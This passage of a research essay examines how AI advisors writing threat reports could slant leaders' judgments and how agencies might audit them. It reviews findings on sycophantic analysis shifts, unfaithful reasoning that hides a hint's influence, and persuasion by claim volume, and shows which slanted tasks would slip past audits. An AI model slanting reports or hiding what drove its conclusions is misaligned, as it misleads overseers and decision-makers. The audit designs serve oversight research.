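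Most threat reports state a judgment, and an exculpatory list would usually accompany it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested a similar combination. In the study, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The researchers measured, in standard deviations, how much evidence people needed before saying yes.

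| Kind of help | Change in the evidence people required, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with alternatives to explore | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (could be chance) |

Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the recommendation's effect. Letting people explore alternatives did not undo that effect. If the same is true of threat reports, a leader who reads "an attack may be coming" followed by an honest exculpatory list may still demand less proof than one who reads the evidence without the judgment. A word puzzle is very different from a border crisis, but the result gives agencies a reason to test different placements of the list, including before the advisor's conclusion.

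### Why the number of claims matters

Recent experiments on AI persuasion help explain what moves readers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. On UK policy issues, AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours. It also beat professional canvassers at changing opinions and at raising money for Save the Children.

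AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the number of false claims.

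This is a correlation across groups, and groups that made more claims may have differed in other ways. But if readers respond to the number of claims, an exculpatory list has a weakness that likelihood ratios don't capture. The absence of blood stocks at the hospitals outweighs the armour and the cancelled leave combined. A report could still describe the armour and the leave in a dozen true sentences about tank models, rail wagons and hotel bookings, and mention the blood stocks in one line. Readers might then come away alarmed even though the list was complete.

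The advisor would not need argumentative language to do this. In *Just the Facts*, a version of the AI that was not told to persuade, and only supplied relevant facts and counter-arguments, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points on average. The researchers could not distinguish this effect from that of the version told to persuade.

A written report probably has less influence than a conversation. In an earlier experiment by some of Hackenburg's team, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message it had written. If a leader reads the report and then asks the advisor follow-up questions, an audit of the report alone would miss the conversation, which is probably the more persuasive part.

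### Slow steering

An advisor that reports every week could also move a leader gradually. The best test so far is reassuring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. It moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, for a single openly persuasive conversation.

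The covert effect was small probably because users seldom raised the topic and so heard few arguments about it. Secrecy was probably not the cause, since *Just the Facts* found little difference between announced persuasion, unannounced persuasion and plain facts. A leader who receives regular reports on State B would lack that protection, because every report is about State B.

Small shifts can also build up if the reader treats each report as new evidence. Suppose a leader starts at 5%, and each report is slanted just enough to multiply the odds of an attack by 1.2. After four reports the probability is 9.8%, and after five it is 11.6%, which justifies an alert. No single report moves it by more than two points, so a reviewer reading them one at a time might find nothing alarming. This calculation assumes that the leader forgets nothing and hears nothing else, but persuasion fades. *The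 Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, 14% of AI's effect remained. Fading protects less against weekly reports, because each one renews the impression left by the last.

It may also matter whether the AI argues for or against what the reader already believes. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which AI conversations reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days but did not increase it when the AI argued on their side. To bring about an alert, an AI advisor might only need to make a leader less than 90% sure that no attack is coming, without convincing the leader that one is.

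Sceptics doubt that these findings carry over to ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that models which out-persuade experts in studies have had no visible effect of that kind in the real world, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can use them. Velez and colleagues similarly conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation. This objection is weaker for leaders, who read threat reports as part of their job, than for voters, who can ignore a chatbot.

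### How far ordinary readers stand in for officials

Almost everyone in these experiments was a member of the public, usually recruited online, with little at stake. Officials have more experience weighing reports, and have staff who can challenge an advisor's account. Prior knowledge does seem to help. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment on people supervising AI, they found that participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not. The researchers expect that advantage to shrink as models improve.

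Other results suggest that expertise gives limited protection. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who knew more about the task were better at it, but a recommendation lowered their standard of evidence as much as it did for people who knew less. None of them were professionals, so this is weak evidence about officials. The ACH experiments included working professionals, and the matrix did not rid them of bias.

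Experts may also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who formed their own opinion first tended to disregard AI advice even when it was more accurate. A general who has watched State B for 20 years might also disregard an AI advisor, in which case neither a slanted report nor an honest list of exculpatory evidence would have much effect.

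Officials reading a threat report may also know less about its subject from other sources than the public knows about domestic policy. People who discuss housing policy with a chatbot have their own experience of housing, and most have heard the arguments before. A leader may know almost nothing about State B's field hospitals except what the report contains. The persuasion experiments could therefore understate how much a threat report can change the views of even a sophisticated reader.

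For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months following the development of a system that predicts cerebral palsy from videos of infants. The hospital clinicians who tried it did not need an explanation of how the model worked, and came to trust its predictions once a simple graph let them compare the output with their own assessment of the child. Only three clinicians and nine infants took part, and unlike a leader reading a threat report, the clinicians had examined each infant themselves.

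## How language models perform when they run these techniques

Structured techniques are slow and hard to learn, and they work best in teams. For these reasons, Roberts (2025) proposed giving the routine work to language models in a talk to cybersecurity analysts, *LLM SATs FTW*. Models complete the forms easily. In tests, however, the techniques improved some models' work and harmed others', and many models changed their findings when the user asked for a particular result.

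### How a model fills in the forms

Roberts's ACH tool prompts the model in separate requests to turn a question into a list of hypotheses, list evidence for and against each one, and score them. The tool saves the results as a spreadsheet for a person to review. According to mattdot's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, each score runs from −5 to +5 and the program adds them up. Supporting evidence therefore counts as much as contrary evidence, which is not what Heuer recommended. The tool takes only a question, so the model supplies the evidence as well as the scores. An agency using it on State B would have to add the case file, or the model might list plausible evidence that nobody had reported.

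The same notes warn against asking a model for the whole matrix in one prompt, because a model that has just proposed a hypothesis may rate the evidence to suit it. The warning comes from the experience of two tool builders, not from a controlled test. In the other builder's tool, the model rates one cell at a time and ordinary code combines the ratings.

Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, take this division of labour further in a design for forecasting from news articles. The model rates how strongly each warning sign points to each hypothesis, from −1 to +1. Code then weights each sign by the variance of its ratings, so a sign with the same rating for every hypothesis gets a weight of zero. They have not yet reported results. Applied to State B, with the ratings in the earlier matrix halved, the formula gives the hospitals without blood stocks a weight of 0.72,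 the advance notice 0.50, and the armour and the cancelled leave 0.17 each.

| Facts supplied | Attack preparation | Routine exercise | Show of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | −0.72 | +1.14 | +0.19 |
| Armour and leave only | +0.25 | −0.08 | +0.08 |

Given all four facts, the weighting breaks the tie between the exercise and the show of force and puts all three hypotheses in the right order, but given only two, it ranks the attack first. Code can guarantee that the total follows from the ratings, but not that the ratings are fair or that the rows represent the evidence in the file. The model also rates how strongly a sign implies a hypothesis, which makes it easy to confuse the probability of the sign given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the sign, a problem that affects ACH in general.

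Developers can also use code to prevent blank entries. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system that investigates faults in heavy-vehicle software. For every explanation, the model must enter at least one piece of counter-evidence or state that it found none. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool in which code creates a slot for every combination of control action and type of error. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Such rules make a model consider cases it might have skipped. But an auditor cannot treat a full set of entries as evidence of careful analysis, because the software requires one.

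Roberts's assumptions tool can return entries that reveal little. In the trial mentioned earlier, on a report about North Korean IT workers, it returned items such as "The document assumes that North Korean IT workers are involved in cybercrime activities". That appears to be one of the report's findings rather than an unstated premise behind them. The equivalent for State B would be "the report assumes that State B has moved armour near the border", which would fill a line on the form without exposing an unstated premise. Roberts concludes that models are not a replacement for analysts, and has a person review the output.

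Developers can also train a model in the method instead of describing it in a prompt. In *AgentCDM* (2025), small models trained on ACH-style reasoning combined the answers of several other models. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, this raised scores by 22.5 and 29.3 percentage points over two of the models working alone, and beat models that only had the ACH procedure in their prompt. The gain may come as much from training and pooling answers as from ACH, and the models did not have to generate hypotheses because the exam lists the possible answers.

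### A test of twelve techniques on fifteen models

The largest test so far covers coming up with hypotheses, the step that most experiments on people left out. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built the HypoArena benchmark from 988 documents, including research papers, accident investigations and accounts of computer failures. They removed the conclusions and asked 15 models to propose explanations worth investigating, with evidence for each.

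In one condition, each model answered directly. In the other, it chose techniques from a library of 12 adapted from intelligence work, including ACH, structured brainstorming and building a chronology, and passed each technique's results to the next. Another language model then compared answers in pairs, judging each pair once in each order, and the researchers converted its verdicts into ratings similar to those used in chess, centred on 1,500.

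The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60. If the ratings work as they do in chess, Kimi using the techniques would win about 62% of comparisons with Kimi answering directly, while Opus using them would win only about 42% against Opus answering directly. A model's initial performance did not predict whether the techniques would improve it.

Averaged over all 15 models, the change was almost exactly zero, but the published ratings show a clear split by type of case.

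| Type of case | Average change in rating | Models that gained | Models that lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine, machine learning, social science | −25 | 3 | 12 |
| Finance, computer failures, accidents | +25 | 11 | 4 |

The second group is closer to threat reporting, because the model has to offer several explanations for a messy set of records. In the scientific cases it submits only one hypothesis, so techniques that widen the list help less. Kimi's large gain accounts for part of the benefit, but without it the average gain in the second group is still +16. This modestly supports the idea that structured techniques help in generating hypotheses, even though ACH has done little for people's final judgments. The judge assessed whether the explanations were well grounded, distinct and useful, so the results do not show that the models reached more correct conclusions. None of the cases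 came from intelligence work.

In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues describe a failure they call candidate compression, in which a model using the techniques works out a rich set of explanations but submits only a few. They found this in several of the logs they inspected, but did not measure how often it happened or show that it caused the lost points.

Compression could undo the technique's main benefit in a threat report. An advisor might consider an exercise, a show of force and a fear of attack by the neighbour in its working notes, but include columns only for an attack and a show of force in the final matrix. As shown earlier, dropping the exercise column raises the estimated probability of attack even if every fact stays in. A reviewer who had the notes would notice the missing column at once, and would not need to suspect a motive, because a model that cuts too much when summarising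 leaves the same gap as one that omits the column deliberately.

### High marks for almost everything

HypoArena also tested two ways of grading, with the judge comparing answers in pairs and scoring each one separately from 1 to 5 on qualities such as grounding, insight and breadth. In the scientific cases, 95% to 98% of these separate scores were 4 or higher. The gap between the highest and lowest pairwise ratings was 345 to 490 points, depending on the subject, while the models' average scores on the five-point scale were all within one point of each other.

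The grading method also changed the ranking. The researchers anonymously entered reference answers derived from the experts' own documents. These answers ranked eighth in the pairwise comparison but first on the five-point scale. Zhong and colleagues suggest that when there is no single correct answer, it is easier for a judge to prefer one of two submissions than to give either a low mark.

An agency that has a model grade each threat report against a rubric should therefore expect good marks for nearly all of them. The two-fact report on State B is clear, well sourced and logical, and might well get a 4. Its weakness would be much easier to see beside a second report that mentioned the advance notice. If both reports omitted the notice, comparing them would work no better than scoring each one separately.

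Single comparisons are also unreliable. When the researchers repeated the exercise with a different judge model, the two judges agreed on only 66% of individual verdicts, although their overall rankings were very similar. Human experts' rankings matched the first judge's closely in finance but much less well in biomedicine. The verdicts become dependable in aggregate, when there are thousands of them, but an auditor looking at one urgent report has far fewer. Human graders of intelligence reports had the same problem.

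The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) summarises a test that applied ODNI's rating scale to Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. John Borek and Seth Marcotte found that the models struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions and judgments. The models earned their highest ratings for communication, which included analysis of alternatives and clear argument. A model's report could therefore discuss alternatives persuasively but describe the reliability of the underlying facts badly.

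### When the user wants a particular answer

An official who asks about State B usually has some idea of the answer, so it matters whether a model's analysis depends on what the user hopes to find. Allen and Peterson (2026) tested this in *Intelligence Without Integrity* using simulated prices at 50 hospitals, so they knew the true effect. A merger involving 18 of the hospitals gradually raised prices in three of six departments and had no effect in the others. By the end, the average rise across all departments was 4.17%, but a sound, simpler analysis that averaged over the whole period would find about 2%.

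Fourteen models analysed the data by writing and running code. The researchers varied only the opening request. In the neutral version, the user wanted to find out whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the second version, the user wanted to show that they do, and in the third, that they do not. The study produced 2,160 analyses, including repeated runs and runs on a second dataset that relabelled the hospitals as shops.

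Allen and Peterson measured accuracy by how close a model's estimates came to the truth under the neutral request. To measure what they call integrity, they took the model's average estimate for each department under the neutral request (N) and under the request to show no rise (P), and calculated

compliance = (N − P) ÷ N

Integrity is the average compliance across the six departments, with the sign reversed. If a model's estimates fell from 4% to 1% in every department, its compliance would be 0.75 and its integrity −0.75. A model whose estimates did not change would score 0.

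Asking the better models to show a rise generally raised their estimates, and asking them to show no rise moved the estimates towards zero. The effect was strong for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were also among the most accurate under the neutral request. More accurate models were often easier to push away from the correct estimate, and newer models tended to be both more accurate and less stable.

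The integrity score could make accurate models look unusually stable or unstable by chance, because it divides by the model's neutral estimate. For an accurate model, that estimate should be near zero in the three departments where the merger had no effect. If it changed from 0.1% to 0.3% in one of those departments, that alone would raise the model's integrity by a third of a point. The main finding does not depend on this formula, however, because the plain estimates of price rises and the retail dataset show the same pattern.

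Allen and Peterson argue that when a user says "I want to show", a model could present its findings sympathetically or suggest other analyses without changing the estimate itself. This is their reply to the objection that such a user is asking for advocacy and that a helpful assistant should provide it. The objection matters less for an AI advisor, since a leader who receives a threat report usually does not see the request that produced it.

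The models' methods also varied with the request. An ideal analysis had to allow for the merger's gradual effect, but few models did this under any request. The most capable models were overrepresented among those that did, mostly when the user wanted to show a rise. Allowing for the delay can make the measured effect larger. Using this method mainly when it helped the user's case was biased, but a reviewer who saw only one of these analyses would have no reason to object, because the method itself was correct.

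The cause of the trade-off is still uncertain. Allen and Peterson suggest that the skills that let a model see several ways to analyse data and understand what a user means also give it more ways to produce the answer the user wants. Training on human approval could add to this. If they are right, a more capable model might produce a matrix that is both more slanted and harder to fault. But they tested 14 models from four companies, and developers could train for stability directly, so the pattern may not hold for later models.

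Models can also accept a false premise in the question. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four models on business scenarios in which a manager gave flawed instructions. Some models challenged the instructions, while others tended to go along with them. An agency choosing a model to run a key assumptions check would want to know whether it tends to challenge flawed instructions.

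### Seeing connections in unrelated events

The cancelled leave and the armour near the border might be parts of one plan or unrelated. Language models may connect such events too readily. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with 100 people on each of three tasks. In one task, participants were given descriptions of events that might or might not be linked, such as a surge of emails before a promotion decision, and rated the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 meant uncertain.

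| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| People | 4.34 |
| Nine models | 5.37 |
| GPT-5.2, the most recent OpenAI model tested | 6.24 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the models' ratings, but they stayed about 11% above people's. The four models tested did respond to evidence, rating a connection at about 2.6 when the order of events counted against it and at least 6.6 when records directly confirmed it. They went wrong mainly when the evidence was ambiguous, as it usually is in threat reports.

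The other two tasks tested whether the amount of information affected the models' choices. In one, people and models read about two groups with the same ratio of good to bad behaviour, but with twice as many statements about one of them. People chose a teammate from the less-described group 46% of the time, and models 15%. The gap was smaller in a similar choice between two companies, where people picked the less-described company 40% of the time and models 31%. In a follow-up, four models usually favoured the group or company with more statements even when its record was slightly worse.

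This suggests how a sincere advisor could overstate the danger from State B. If the file contains three reports of the leave order and one of the advance notice, the number of reports may sway the model as well as the information they add. The rule of one row per event would help only if the model recognised that the three reports described the same event. Mai and colleagues also found that reminding models to consider uncertainty and other explanations made them less likely to infer a connection. A column for "routine exercise" might serve as such a reminder, but Mai and colleagues did not test a matrix.

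The scenarios came from everyday life, and several of the models were old or small. A rating above 4 was also not clearly a mistake, since the events were suggestive and people's ratings averaged above 4 too. The result is a good reason to test AI advisors on ambiguous military evidence, but it does not show how large an error to expect there.

### Tests on security material

Direct tests on security material are less developed. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 real reports about state-linked and other hacking groups. The models had to extract basic facts, such as which group was responsible and how it got in. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, and roughly a quarter of what the models extracted was wrong. Earlier studies that used sentences or short paragraphs had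 found better results.

According to the researchers, a full report on one group also mentions other groups and earlier attacks, and the models mixed these up. The models also gave different answers to the same request and stated more confidence than their accuracy justified. Newer models probably extract facts better, but such mix-ups remain relevant. An advisor that attached an old mobilisation order to the present crisis would enter a false row in the matrix, even if it did every later step correctly.

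*What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) comes closer to ACH. It compared language models with untrained people on ten documents about possible terrorist activity. Some models proposed hypotheses freely, while others followed set steps and wrote down their intermediate analysis. This preliminary study measured only whether they found the relevant facts and whether their hypotheses matched an answer key, so a model could do well on both measures and still rank the hypotheses badly. It left bias and the soundness of the procedure for later work.

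### Whether the matrix produced the conclusion

A language model may reach its conclusion first and fill in the matrix afterwards, although a reader will naturally assume that the conclusion came from the matrix. The official's question, the order of the documents or a pattern learned in training could determine the answer, and the model could then write 12 plausible ratings to match it. The UK analysts who used ACH mostly did not base their conclusions on their scores either.

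*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) measured a related problem. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. When the hint changed their choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and current ones may behave differently. If the same omission occurred in a threat report, the official's leading question would decide the ranking without appearing in the matrix.

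Having code add up the scores solves part of this problem, because the ranking then has to follow from the cells. But some designs let the model override the result. In an optional version of Aperstein and colleagues' proposed system, one AI agent argues for each hypothesis and another acts as judge. The judge's choice replaces the matrix's result, and the matrix is kept for auditors. An auditor should therefore find out which part of the system made the final decision before reading the matrix as an explanation of it.

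None of these experiments shows a model deliberately using a completed matrix to mislead a reader. Allen and Peterson told the models which result the user wanted, and the models that linked unrelated events had no apparent reason to prefer a connection. The closest evidence comes from the data-analysis experiment by Miao and colleagues, in which agents' assigned beliefs shaped reports that passed review. A direct test would give a model an aim of its own, such as triggering an alert, along with a full case file and a required matrix. Researchers would then check whether readers moved further from the right answer than they did when the same model had no such aim.

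An auditor can test how much a conclusion depends on the matrix without settling the question of motive. If the auditor reverses the ratings for the hospitals and the advance notice, the advisor's estimate of the likelihood of an attack should rise sharply. If the estimate barely changes, it depends mainly on something other than those ratings.

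## Audits in which the advisor does not fill in its own form

An audit of a threat report involves at least five tasks: naming the hypotheses, searching the case file, rating the evidence, writing the exculpatory list and reading the result. An AI advisor that fills in its own forms does the first four, and the leader may be the only person who reads the result.

The State B case gives a rough idea of which tasks an agency should take away from the advisor first. In each row below, the advisor slants one task in a way described earlier, and everything else is done honestly. The correct probability of attack is 1.2%.

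| Task the advisor slants | How | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the hypotheses | Leaves out the exercise | 7.8% |
| Searching the case file | Reports only the armour and the leave | 12.2% |
| Rating the evidence | Moves each likelihood by 0.1 | 6.1% |
| Writing the exculpatory list | Lists only State B's denial | 12.3% |

Of the four tasks, only the search and the list can push the probability of attack past the leader's 10% threshold when the advisor slants just one task. Both should be given to someone else together, because a second searcher achieves nothing if the advisor can leave the findings off the list. The other two tasks still matter because the effects of slanting them multiply. If the advisor both leaves out the exercise and shifts the ratings, the probability of attack reaches 31.5%, even with all four facts in the report.

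### Fixing the hypotheses and the expected evidence first

In the design that requires the least effort, the leader's staff write down the question, the hypotheses and what they would expect to see under each one, and lock the list before the advisor reports. For State B, they might write that an army preparing to attack would stock its field hospitals with blood, and that a state holding an exercise would usually announce it. The advisor must then mark each line as observed, looked for but not observed, or not looked for.

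In this kind of audit, the advisor doesn't choose the matrix's columns or most of its rows. If the staff also write down the likelihoods, the advisor can't adjust them after seeing which conclusion they support. The answer "nobody looked" is also useful, because the staff then know what to ask collectors for next.

A locked list could omit evidence the staff did not foresee, such as an intercepted call in which a general complains about rehearsals for a parade. The advisor should be free to add rows for such evidence, but the software should mark them as late additions and calculate the result with and without them. If the two results differ greatly, the conclusion depends on evidence the advisor picked.

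### A second search of the case file

A second person or another AI system searches the same case file for exculpatory evidence, and the auditor counts the strong items that the advisor left out. The auditor needs to define "strong" in advance, for example as at least twice as likely if no attack is coming as if one is. By that standard, the two-fact report on State B omits both strong items, the missing blood stocks (4.3 to 1) and the advance notice (2.5 to 1). State B's denial would not count as strong.

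The second searcher should finish searching before reading the advisor's report. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes a study by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, who used safety methods from aviation and nuclear power to examine how AI companies review code written by AI agents. They concluded that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation tends to accept its stated intent, which makes the review less independent. They worked from the companies' public documents and did not measure the effect, but the precaution requires no extra work.

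A person searching the file may not have time to read all of it. Suppose it contains 200 documents, including one that reports the missing blood stocks and another that reports the advance notice. The searcher reads a random sample and has an 80% chance of recognising each exculpatory item in it.

| Documents read | Chance of finding at least one item | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | Under 1% |
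| 60 | 42% | 6% |
| 100 | 64% | 16% |
| 200 | 96% | 64% |

Finding either item would prevent the needless alert, but a sample of 60 documents would miss both more than half the time. When a leader is about to act on a report, the audit should therefore cover the whole file.

Samples work much better for discovering whether an advisor habitually omits evidence. Suppose one report in ten has both omissions. A searcher who reads 60 of the 200 documents behind each of 100 reports has a 99% chance of finding at least one omission. Reading all 200 behind each of 30 reports takes the same effort but gives a 95% chance.

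Two outside searchers can also estimate how much both of them missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. If one finds eight exculpatory items, the other finds six, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12. Together they have found ten, so about two remain. The estimate assumes the searchers work independently. If they overlook the same kinds of evidence, their lists will share too many items and the estimate will be too low.

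This design doesn't correct the hypotheses or the ratings. It also depends on the 80% figure. An auditor can check that figure by planting exculpatory items in a copy of an old file and counting how many the searcher finds.

### Mirrored cases

To make a mirrored case, the auditor copies a test case and changes one detail that should not matter. The auditor might replace State B's name with that of a friendly state, or present the same documents in reverse order with their dates intact. The advisor reports on both versions, and the auditor compares the estimates.

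Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so the auditor needs to run both versions repeatedly. Suppose 20 runs with State B's name give an average attack probability of 9%, and 20 runs with the friendly state's name give 4%. If the standard deviation within each version is 3 percentage points, the standard error of the difference is 3 × √(2 ÷ 20), or about 0.95 points. The 5-point gap is more than five times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

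A gap between names can be fair. If State B has invaded its neighbours before, the prior for an attack may be higher. Raising it from 5% to 10%, and lowering the exercise's prior to match, raises the probability of an attack given the full file from 1.2% to 2.6%. The auditor should therefore also compare the likelihoods. If an advisor thinks State B would send empty hospitals ahead of an attack but a friendly state would not, it should be able to point to something in the file that explains the difference. A gap that appears when only the order of the documents changes is harder to justify.

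Mirrored cases cannot detect an advisor that exaggerates every state's hostility equally, because both versions would be wrong by the same amount. Changing a country's name may also fail to disguise it, since place names, weapons and details of past crises can still identify it.

### Raters who do not know the conclusion

In another design, independent raters fill in the matrix without seeing the advisor's report, its conclusion or one another's ratings. They receive fixed rows and columns, and for each cell they rate how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true. Code then combines their ratings with the priors to give the auditor an independent estimate of each hypothesis's probability. The auditor can also see which of the advisor's ratings fall outside the raters' range.

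The experiments on human analysts offer some support for having people rate the cells and a computer add up the ratings. The UK analysts who used ACH were good at judging which evidence was useful but bad at combining it. The Melbourne researchers advise using at least three raters, which would mean 36 ratings for State B's 12 cells. That is not much work.

An agency could go further and give each rater only one row. Someone who rates only the cancelled leave can't tell whether a slightly higher number would push the total past the threshold. But that person can't notice when two rows overlap, so someone else has to check. The raters also depend on whoever chose the rows. If those rows are the armour and the cancelled leave, honest raters will arrive at about 12%.

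### Records of many reports

An advisor that raises the estimate only slightly in each report may pass all of these checks every time, but a long record can reveal the pattern. Each time the advisor reports, a separate team estimates the probability of attack from the same case file, and a log records which estimate was higher. If the advisor leans neither higher nor lower than the team, its estimate should be the higher one about half the time.

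Suppose the log covers 24 reports. The sign test gives the chance of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if the advisor's estimate were equally likely to be higher or lower in each report. It would be higher in 15 or more reports about 15% of the time, so a count of 15 would be unremarkable. It would be higher in 18 or more only 1.1% of the time, so a count of 18 would justify an investigation. The test uses only the direction of each difference, not its size, so it can detect a slant that would look trivial in a single report.

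The log can also miss a real slant. If the advisor's estimate is higher in three out of four reports over the long run, the log will reach 18 out of 24 only 61% of the time. If the true share is 60%, it will reach 18 about 10% of the time, and even 100 reports tested to a similar standard would reveal the slant less than half the time. Weekly reports on one crisis also provide less information than the same number of reports on separate crises, because a single misjudgment can affect them all.

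A log of omissions needs the same comparison with a second team. An auditor can't assume that an honest advisor would omit equal amounts of evidence for and against an attack, because most peacetime case files contain more signs of peace, so a fair summary would leave out more of them too.

The test shows only that the advisor and the team differ, and the team may be the one with the slant. Forecasts can help settle which one it is. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners for The Cipher Brief, proposes recording each judgment as it is made, forbidding later revision, and scoring it once the outcome is known. It notes that this measures accuracy and does not by itself improve it. Suppose an advisor gives a 12.2% probability of attack in each of 24 separate crises and no attack follows. The chance of seeing no attacks would be 4.4% if its forecasts were right, and 75% if the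 true probability were 1.2% in each crisis.

Attacks are rare, so this evidence accumulates slowly. The agency should also ask the advisor to forecast smaller events, such as whether blood supplies will reach the hospitals within two weeks. The agency will learn those answers sooner, but an advisor could forecast supplies accurately and still slant its judgment of intentions.

### Assigned and sincere dissenters

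Intelligence services have long tried to get a second opinion by telling someone to argue against the prevailing view. Two experiments from the University of California, Berkeley, suggest that this works less well than hearing from someone who really disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a first-person account by one of the researchers, describes both studies. In the first, participants in groups of four used computers to discuss how much to compensate an injured person, but the other members' messages were scripted. Some participants met no dissent, some met a person who sincerely favoured a much larger payment, and some met a person the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. Both dissenters made the same arguments. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides more evenly, while those who faced the devil's advocate produced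 more thoughts in support of their original position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a better devil's advocate would help. Groups discussed a management problem with a dissenter whose comments followed a script. In one version, everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed the position the experimenter had assigned. Even then, only the groups with a sincere dissenter produced more solutions. The paper suggests that people see little point in persuading someone who is playing a part.

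These experiments measured thoughts and solutions rather than the accuracy of judgments. The "sincere" dissenter was an accomplice reading a script, so the effect came from what the others believed about the dissenter. Assigned dissent may still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared two forms of assigned dissent in 25 groups working on a planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, in which the dissenter also proposes an alternative plan.

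Telling a second model to attack an AI advisor's report is the obvious shortcut, but leaders will know that the model is following an instruction and may discount its arguments, as the Berkeley participants did. A second search is probably less vulnerable to this because it mainly produces a list of documents. The leader can read State B's advance notice without caring whether the searcher believes in it.

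### Israel's devil's advocate office and Team B

Israel has the best-known permanent office for this work. According to Al Majalla, military intelligence created it in 1974, after failing to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes how it works. Kuperwasser headed the research division whose assessments the office criticises, so he knew it well but was not neutral. Experienced officers write papers against the official assessment, which go directly to the head of military intelligence and all major decision-makers. The office also writes papers on sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment considers unlikely. Separately, any analyst may write a "different opinion" memo, but few do.

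In September 2023 the prevailing view was that Hamas, the group ruling Gaza, wanted quiet. The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit challenged this view, as the unit's founders had intended. He did so four times in the three weeks before the attack of 7 October, twice in notes that went to senior military and political decision-makers, according to a letter he wrote afterwards, reported in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Hanauer and Connell (2024) conclude in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* that Israeli intelligence had few processes able to challenge established assumptions credibly, and that leaders rejected reports that contradicted them. An independent reviewer with direct access to leaders can therefore be right and still have no effect. An agency that audits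 an AI advisor should decide in advance who must respond to a finding, and by when.

INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a 2023 book by three authors with experience of the field. They found that analysts often stated their arguments too vaguely for anyone to attack them, or mixed several together. They also found that the office that checks the analysts worked better when the head of military intelligence trusted its chief, and that the flood of digital information was widening the gap between the office's resources and the analysts'. Locked hypotheses and numerical estimates would help with the vagueness, and an AI searcher could narrow the gap in reading capacity.

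The office's worst-case papers guard against complacency but would do little to correct an advisor that exaggerates threats. The Team B exercise of 1976 shows how a second opinion can add to an alarming view. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts reassess parts of the Soviet threat using the agency's own intelligence. The panel on Soviet strategic aims, led by the historian Richard Pipes, consisted largely of people already known for seeing a greater Soviet threat than the agency did. It concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. That year's official estimate was also more alarming than earlier ones, although how much of the change came from Team B is disputed.

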